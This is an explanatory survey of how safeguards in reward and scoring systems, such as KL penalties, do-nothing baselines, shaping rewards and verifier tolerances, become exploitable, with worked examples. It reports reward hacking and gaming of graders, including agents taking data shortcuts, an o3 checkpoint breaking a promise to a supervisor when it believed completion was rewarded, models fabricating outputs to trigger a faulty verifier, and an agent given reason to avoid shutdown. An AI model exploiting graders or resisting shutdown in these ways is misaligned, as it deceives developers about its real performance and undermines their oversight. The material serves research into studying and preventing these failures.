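# How safeguards in scoring and training systems become exploitable

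## Scores, optimizers and the safeguards added to scoring systems

Developers use scores to train and select many AI systems. A program, a person or another model assigns a number to what the system produces, and a procedure then changes the system, or picks among its outputs, to raise that number. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score. The *optimizer* is whatever acts to raise it or is selected for raising it. This can be a training process, a model or, in other fields, a chess player or a trader. Because scores are noisy and incomplete, designers add safeguards to keep the process steady, such as deductions for drifting too far from a trusted model or default values for missing data. Each safeguard responds to behaviour in a fixed way, and an optimizer can come to rely on that response, rather than on doing the task, to raise its score.

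*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical household robot whose designer wants every object put back where it belongs. The robot's reward (the score used in training) depends on how little clutter is visible, so it can earn that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Visible clutter is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Researchers use the term *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, for cases where a system scores well by the stated measure while failing its purpose.

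Suppose now that the robot's camera sometimes fails, and the designer adds a rule that records last week's average score whenever no picture arrives. This is reasonable as long as failures are random. But if last week's average was 7 out of 10 and today's room would earn a 2, the robot can gain five points by covering the camera, without moving any toys. The rule is a *stabilizing mechanism*, a part of a scoring or training system meant to reduce noise, drift, bias or missing data, and was never part of the goal. The five points come from an *exploitable regularity*, a predictable response of the evaluator that raises the score without better performance of the task.

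### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, before modern machine learning, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, also gives the better-known short form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That sentence covers four different failures, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed in 2018 and *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats. In the regressional case, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal case, optimization pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal case, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the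 example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial case, the system actively manipulates the proxy. The 2022 paper set this case aside because the models it studied were too weak for it, which is no longer true of the strongest models.

How much harm follows depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus this discrepancy, *M = G + ξ*. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score goes with a worse result among the top values of the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the two ends of the range, where the goal either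 reaches its maximum or falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

Some scoring errors are harmless. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator which adds the same constant to every score still ranks all outputs correctly, so picking the highest scorer remains safe. The same applies to safeguards. A default score of 7 would change nothing if every room received it, but the robot would have reason to seek it out if only messy rooms could receive it.

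Exploitation does not always make the work worse. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt used the vocabulary that a judging model rewarded. The share of the system's explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change, so monitoring only for a drop in quality would have missed the exploitation.

### The kinds of safeguard

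Five kinds of stabilizing mechanism recur across the fields where people have studied the problem.

| Kind | Problem it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Optimization carries the system away from behaviour that people trust | A deduction that grows as a model departs from an earlier version |
| Average | Scores are noisy, and some questions are easier than others | Subtracting the mean score of several answers to one question |
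| Default | Evidence is missing or thin | A provisional rating for a new player |
| Correction | The evaluator favours an irrelevant feature | An adjustment for the length of an answer |
| Tolerance | Correct answers differ in trivial ways | Accepting 0.333 for one third |

Research on reward hacking mostly mentions such safeguards as remedies. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, lists penalties for drift and the removal of length bias among the existing defences. These often help, but the optimizer works on the total score, after every deduction and adjustment, and the total doesn't show which part represents the goal and which part is there for stability. Developers may also regard the stabilizing part as temporary. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls most of the lesser-known devices for restraining optimization "scaffolding",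 which developers add to stabilize one setup and drop in the next generation of models.

The exploitation of safeguards has no settled name, so the evidence about it is scattered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses five terms to distinguish its subject from related ones, including training-gaming, evaluation-gaming and metagaming. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts mechanisms into four levels (feature, representation, evaluator and environment), and a faulty safeguard could fall under more than one of them. Fields outside machine learning use different terms again. Designers of rating systems worry about players who lose on purpose, and financial economists worry about traders who can predict how a market maker (a trader or program that continuously quotes buying and selling prices) will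 change its quotes.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Most of the machine-learning evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to each possible answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that assigns probabilities in this way is called a *policy*. In the form Lambert's textbook describes, one round of training goes as follows.

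1. The policy generates several answers to a question from a dataset.
2. An evaluator scores each complete answer. It may be a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between answers, or a verifier, which marks an answer right or wrong.
3. The training program computes each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the average it is compared with. If one answer out of four is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each of the others.
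4. The program updates the policy, making the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. In many versions, a penalty holds the policy near a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

Step 3 subtracts the average to reduce noise. Suppose a reward model gives two answers 7 and 8 points. Without the subtraction, the update would push up the probability of both, and which one gained would depend heavily on which appeared more often in the sample. Subtracting the average makes the update push the higher-scoring answer up and the other down. Lambert shows that subtracting a number that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and so a uniform push on all answers cancels out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO),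 a widely used method, takes its average over the answers to the same question, but has further steps that complicate this result.

The penalty in step 5 addresses a different trouble. The model entering this stage is already capable, and too much optimization can ruin it: Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters, as well as rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score. The usual remedy changes the objective from reward alone to

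$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β a number that sets how much drift costs.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The quantity in that formula, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes *x* it is

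$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For a yes-or-no question, the reference model might give each answer a probability of 50%. After some training, the policy gives yes 90% and no 10%. With natural logarithms, yes contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.53, and no contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.16. The divergence is the sum, about 0.37. A single term can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

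The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the reference model first, the same pair gives 0.51. The penalty normally puts the policy first, which heavily penalizes favouring answers the reference model considered unlikely. If the reference model had given yes only 1%, a policy that gives it 90% would have a divergence of 3.8, ten times as large. At β = 0.1, that subtracts 0.38 points of reward. If yes earns one point and no earns nothing, the move raises the average reward by 0.89 points, more than the penalty removes, so the penalty discourages drift but does not forbid it. With real models nobody can sum over every possible text, so training programs estimate the divergence from sampled answers, which creates other difficulties.

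Most systems trained on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert's textbook. Recipes for reasoning models often dropped it, and Lambert reports in his lecture that the makers of the agent models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also left it out. In a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they set the penalty to zero.

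### Three routes to exploitation

A regularity in an evaluator or training method can shape behaviour in three ways, which need different evidence and probably different fixes.

The simplest is *blind selection*: training favours a behaviour because it scores well, and the model need not represent the safeguard. Wahi stresses that keeping the outputs with high scores is enough for this to happen. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing a phrase to which the evaluator wrongly gives top marks, and no other answer scores as high, a program that draws a hundred answers and returns the best will return one with the phrase 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Neither the model nor the program contains any description of the flaw. Training on such scores also tends to favour the phrase, but the habit then persists in the model.

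In *deliberate exploitation*, a model or a person works out the rule and acts on it. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with optional shortcuts in the data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of predicting from the features. This failed on hidden data with new users. Judging models classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. In the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time, for example by naming the shortcut. This is evidence that the agents recognised the problem, but recognition may not have caused the behaviour, since an agent might comment on a shortcut it would have taken anyway.

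Højmark and colleagues directly tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader, the program scoring its outputs, affect its behavior by changing those beliefs. They took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; another copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment did not test any particular safeguard, but a model that adjusts to what it believes a grader rewards could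 presumably adjust to a safeguard too.

The third route, *update bias*, occurs when the update rule itself shifts the policy toward a behaviour that earns no extra reward. Random rewards provide a clean test, because if a coin toss decides every score, no kind of answer earns more than another on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied this case with clipping, which stabilizes training by stopping an update from raising a token's probability further once it has grown by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before clipping takes effect, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They found that under random rewards, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, concentrating its probability on fewer answers.

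Researchers dispute whether that drift also improves the answers, and the evidence for an improvement is weaker than the evidence for a loss of variety. Rulin Shao and colleagues had earlier found that random rewards raised the mathematical accuracy of some models. They attributed the gain to clipping, which would favour answers the model already leaned towards. Chen and colleagues reject that explanation and argue that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, then trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, so both were rewarded for the same mistakes. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Something in the starting model therefore matters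 beyond the answers it trains on, so a rise in accuracy under random rewards is poor evidence about clipping.

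## Early cases: helper rewards, do-nothing baselines and simulated physics

The oldest well-documented cases come from small simulated worlds and date from well before anyone used reinforcement learning to train language models. Their arithmetic is short enough to check by hand, and researchers have had years to propose fixes and find flaws in those fixes.

### Helper rewards

Some tasks give a reward only on completion. A learner that begins with random movements may almost never complete such a task, so it gets little signal about which movements helped. Designers often add a *helper reward*, which gives extra points for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Like a default score, the helper reward substitutes for missing evidence and isn't part of the goal.

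In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but gave no penalty for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle circled near its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The program received rewards for roughly half of each circle and no penalty for the other half.

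Klassen's slides assign point values to a simplified version. Each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and the helper reward adds 3 for a step in the right direction. In a hypothetical loop of four positions, A, B, C and D, A is farthest from the goal, C is nearest, and B and D are in between. One lap subtracts 4 points for steps and adds 6 in helper rewards, a net gain of 2. Fifty laps add as many points as reaching the goal, and the learner can keep riding after that.

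Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of helper reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With potentials of 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 3 at D, one lap gives the following helper rewards.

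| Step | Naive | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9, discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 |
| C to D | 0 | −3 | 0.81 × (−3.3) = −2.67 |
| D to A | 0 | −3 | 0.729 × (−3) = −2.19 |
| Whole lap | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, a lap now scores −4, the total of its step penalties. Over any path of *n* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted sum, leaving γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s₀*). The learner cannot change where it started, so the second term is the same for every policy. The first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows if there is discounting, and otherwise the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Every policy therefore collects the same total in helper rewards, and the best policy stays the best, for much the same reason that subtracting an average from the reward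 leaves the expected training update unchanged. The argument holds only if the path runs to its end. If a program cuts episodes off after a fixed time without accounting for the last potential, a learner waiting at C keeps 6 points.

Klassen's version of the proof also shows that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal, because the helper reward lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*). Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with this kind of helper reward makes the same updates as one that gets no helper reward but starts with the potentials as its estimates of value. In effect, the designer supplies a first guess at the values, which experience can then correct, and a better guess makes learning easier. For example, in a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, one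 reasonable potential is minus the rough number of steps still needed, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

The theorem also has a necessity half. If a helper reward does not have this form, then there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes the wrong policy optimal. The course notes *Inverse RL* state this result, and the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call it a partial converse because it depends on assumptions about how actions lead from state to state. Other helper rewards do not necessarily mislead in every environment. On the four-position loop, a naive bonus of 1 point per forward step would be safe, because a lap would earn 2 points and lose 4. The bonus would mislead only above 2 points. A designer who knows the whole map can calculate this, but one training an agent to ride a bicycle usually can't.

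The theorem also does not help when the original reward is wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players would try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

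By its own first-hand account, OpenAI trained the CoastRunners agent on the game's own score and added no bonus, assuming the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That would make the case like the bicycle, but OpenAI's account does not support it. Converting the targets to potential-based form would have stopped the boat from circling, but with no separate reward for finishing, the agent would have had nothing to learn. CoastRunners is therefore better evidence about proxy scores than about safeguards, and the bicycle is the clearer case of a harmful addition.

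### Penalties measured against doing nothing

A reward that names only the task gives an agent no reason to care about anything else. A robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase if the vase stands on the shortest path. Nobody can list every object that the robot should leave alone, so researchers proposed a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

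$$r - \beta \, d(s, s'),$$

where *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state, *s′* is a *baseline* state for comparison, *d* measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of a difference. This resembles the KL penalty, with the state of the world in place of the model's behaviour.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but a penalty measured from it also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three distance measures they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the person could eat. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone.

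Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had already suggested in 2017 that the comparison should instead be with the world as it would be if nobody had ever switched the agent on. Later researchers usually model this as an agent that does nothing at every step. In that baseline the person also eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

This baseline has its own flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues showed using a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent loses 1 point for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it takes the vase off at the first step and leaves it off, it ends with 50 − 20 = 30 points, because the vase stays whole when it would have broken in the baseline. The agent can instead collect its 50 points and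 put the vase back on the belt. Once the vase breaks, the world matches the baseline and the penalties stop. If that happens after six penalized steps, the agent ends with 50 − 6 = 44 points. Researchers call undoing the rescue to avoid the penalty *offsetting*.

A smaller penalty does not help. At half a point per step the totals are 40 and 47, and the order is the same, because the agent gets its 50 points either way and any positive penalty decides which total is higher. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best true performance, on a scale where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while several penalties with the do-nothing baseline scored 0 even at their best setting. Most of the penalties that avoided this result applied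 only to irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so they did not penalise it and the agent had nothing to offset.

This happens because the task reward arrives once, when the vase leaves the belt, while the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. The baseline also doesn't indicate which outcome is better. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance.

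### The stepwise baseline and the objections to it

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a remedy that Krakovna and colleagues adopted in modified form. The *stepwise* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The agent then loses 1 point once for lifting the vase, for a total of 49, and loses another point if it puts the vase back, because that is a new change. In the experiments with this baseline, the agent kept the vase safe and left the sushi alone under every penalty.

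A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The remedy is to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

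That removes the reason to undo a rescue, but also the reason to undo harm. Krakovna (2020) described the problem in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In one example, an agent accelerates a car along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The simulated future after accelerating includes a collision, so the agent receives the penalty at once, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking probably does. The original do-nothing baseline, in which the car never set off, gives the agent a reason to stop. In Krakovna's milder example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and has no incentive to close it.

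Krakovna and colleagues themselves point out that doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. The baseline at every moment is therefore a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, extend the objection to any task that needs continuous control. They also criticize the simulated futures. In the simulation, an agent that jumps does nothing afterwards, so it is penalized for a fall even if it had planned its landing.

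Krakovna's post proposes returning to the original baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for as long as the task stays done. In the vase example, 2.5 points for each step with the vase off the belt still adds up to 50 over the episode. Keeping it off the belt earns 30 after penalties, as before, but putting it back after two steps now earns 5 − 6 = −1. The agent therefore keeps the vase safe, and in the driving example it still has an incentive to brake.

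Lindner and colleagues accept that this can work, but see three problems. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harm that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, only points that accumulate along the way. And an agent that earns points for as long as the task stays done has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved. The stepwise baseline is still used despite the objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize doing nothing.

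The distance measure can be exploitable too. One simple measure is based only on how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, and it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as returning becomes impossible. Breaking a hundred vases then brings no larger penalty than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in a world where the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. Every available push was irreversible and received the same penalty, so with all three baselines the agent took the shortest path and jammed the box in a corner. Their own measure, *relative reachability*, is the fraction of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. If all ten states in a world are reachable from the baseline and the agent's action puts three of them out of reach, the measure is 0.3. With this measure, the agent pushed the box to a recoverable place.

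Even a measure that grows with the damage may not separate good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. This penalty favors a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more harmless oxygen. Raising β, the penalty's weight, eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it allows more toxic waste, so no setting gives what the designer wants. The useful range of β can also be so narrow that a designer who starts high and lowers it in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

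### Creatures that drew energy from a simulator

Evolutionary algorithms are an older and cruder kind of optimizer. A program copies a population of candidate designs with random changes, scores them, and breeds the next generation from those with the highest scores. The designs are often tested in a physics simulator, which relies on many approximations and corrections. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand anecdotes about such experiments from 90 submissions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They selected for surprise, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the exploits are, but it records how they worked.

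A safeguard was at fault in Nick Cheney's experiments with soft robots, simulated bodies made of small cells. A simulator advances time in steps, and shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing. As a rule of thumb, Cheney's simulator treated bodies with fewer cells as more stable and used longer steps for them. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the simulator then pushed them upward to correct the impossible position. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

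A rough calculation shows why the long step mattered. A cell moving down at 2 metres per second sinks 2 centimetres in a 0.01-second step and 20 centimetres in a 0.1-second step. If the corrective force grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long yields a hundred times the energy. Two stabilizing mechanisms therefore combined to produce the motion. The rule that saved computing made the errors large, and the corrective force turned them into movement. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

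In the 1990s, Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures exploited an approximation that involved no corrective force. His simulator used the Euler method, which computes each new position as if the velocity stayed constant during the step. This is accurate enough for slow movement, but the errors add energy during fast oscillation. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω*h*)², where ω is the speed of oscillation in radians per second and *h* is the length of the step in seconds. With *h* = 0.1, a slow oscillation with ω = 1 gains 1% per step, while one ten times as fast doubles its energy at every step. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

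Several other cases in the collection are, or appear to be, plain programming errors. Two of them involve collisions or forces, so they are easy to confuse with the soft robots.

| Case | What raised the score | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cheney's soft robots | An upward push that corrected sinking into the ground | Corrective force |
| Sims's swimmers | Energy from integration errors during fast twitching | Approximation error |
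| Sims's jumpers | An error in the collision code that threw a creature upward when two of its corners touched | Bug |
| Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes | A force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which counted as a gentle landing | Bug |
| Robots in the video game NERO | A wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls | Bug in the game engine |

A programmer can correct a bug without losing anything, but deleting the force would have left the soft robots' simulator with no response to bodies that sink into the ground. The researchers had to limit the force's side effects instead.

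A resource limit failed in a similar way outside simulated physics. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, ran under a cap on processor use meant to stop runaway computations. It produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the cap because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

These exploits all came from blind selection, but current agents can also find such flaws by inspection, as the agents in the BAITBENCH experiments did with data shortcuts in 2026.

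Penalties also still produce useless solutions. *RLVP* (2026) studies training in which a program deducts points when an agent breaks a rule. When the researchers removed the reward for completing the task and left only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing useful can avoid every violation. They call this the inaction trap. They removed the reward deliberately, so the result shows how this failure can happen, not how often developers run into it. With the task reward restored, along with credit for meeting requirements and some demonstrations of compliant behaviour, the agents consistently completed most tasks with almost no violations.

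## Scoring errors that a model can learn to trigger

The verifiers that mark a language model's answers during training rely on approximations. A common one is the *numeric tolerance*, which allows for rounding by accepting any answer close enough to the right value. But a tolerance also lets some wrong answers through, as do incomplete tests of code and judging models that accept stock phrases. Developers usually describe such faults by an error rate, which alone is a poor guide to the harm because a model in training can learn to produce whatever mistakes the verifier reliably accepts, even if they were rare at the start.

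### Random errors and the learning signal

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers it rejects. If acceptance earns 1 point and rejection 0, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

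which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin. Below 0, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

Suppose ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.1, so that *J* = 0.7, and the model gets 20% of its answers right. Right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, for an overall average of 0.34. The average advantage is then 0.56 for a right answer and −0.14 for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, these figures would be 0.8 and −0.2, so the verifier's errors shrink both to 70% of their size. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the general form, in which the expected reward is ρ⁺ + *J* for a right answer and ρ⁺ for a wrong one. Subtracting the average removes ρ⁺ and leaves the true signal multiplied by *J*. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the size of the update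 but not its direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, concluded that random errors slow learning but don't change its final result, provided *J* is above 0. At 0 the model drifts, and below 0 wrong answers come to dominate. They tested this by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while flipping some of the verdicts at random. Accuracy started at about 12.8%. After 1,410 training steps it was 20.8% without noise, 18.6% at *J* = 0.7, 13.4% at *J* = 0 and 0.16% at *J* = −0.1. The direction of learning matches the prediction, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy runs with *J* above 0 would have caught up with the noise-free run.

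False positives also did more damage than false negatives. At *J* = 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when all the errors were false positives and 16.0% when all were false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference, because a smaller standard deviation produces a larger update. At the starting accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44 and an update less than half as large for the same *J*.

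Models differ in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, even with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions. Without noise, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of the questions were reversed, although *J* is still 0.4 at that rate.

### Why a predictable error is worse

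The argument so far assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *systematic* if its chance also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but cannot influence random ones.

One hypothetical verifier, A, accepts every right answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. Another, B, makes no mistakes except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, which the model initially uses in 1% of its answers. Before training, B has a *J* of 0.99 and A has a *J* of 0.8. Under A, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average however the model phrases it, so the model can earn more only by being right more often. Under B, the model can get full marks without a single right answer if it learns to always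 write the word. B's false positive rate would then have risen from 1% to 100%, and its *J* would have dropped to 0. B's *J* before training therefore depended on how often the model used the word, as well as on the verifier.

### An experiment with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, sampling four answers to each of 64 questions per step. A verifier with a planted fault gave the rewards, while an exact verifier recorded the true accuracy. Some faulty verifiers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers in a certain format or language, accepted near misses, or accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly" or "python".

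The runs had four kinds of outcome. In *ideal* training, the verifier makes almost no errors and accuracy reaches its highest level. In *delayed* training, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the same level. In a *plateau*, accuracy stops rising well below that level, and in a *collapse* it falls, in some cases almost to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

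| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
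| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Qwen scored about 3 points lower with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers, and 21 or 85 points lower with one that accepted a single keyword. "Delay" understates the effect of random rejections on OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind at the end. The overall pattern held across three repetitions and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

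Systematic false negatives did much less harm. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, because a model that avoids a false negative still has to answer correctly to earn a reward, whereas a false positive rewards a wrong answer.

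### Which triggers do damage

Both keywords earned full marks, so the behaviour that accompanies each word must explain why one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then mostly calculated correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something like a Python program followed by an invented output. In one example, the invented output was about −33.05, but the right answer was 79.637.

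Egashira and colleagues measure this association by the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where *S*ₜ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and *A\**(*y*) is the advantage that the exact verifier would give answer *y*. Take again one right answer out of four, with advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.25. If it appears in two wrong answers, the figure is −0.25.

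They then did 51 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase from OLMo's own answers as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
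| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

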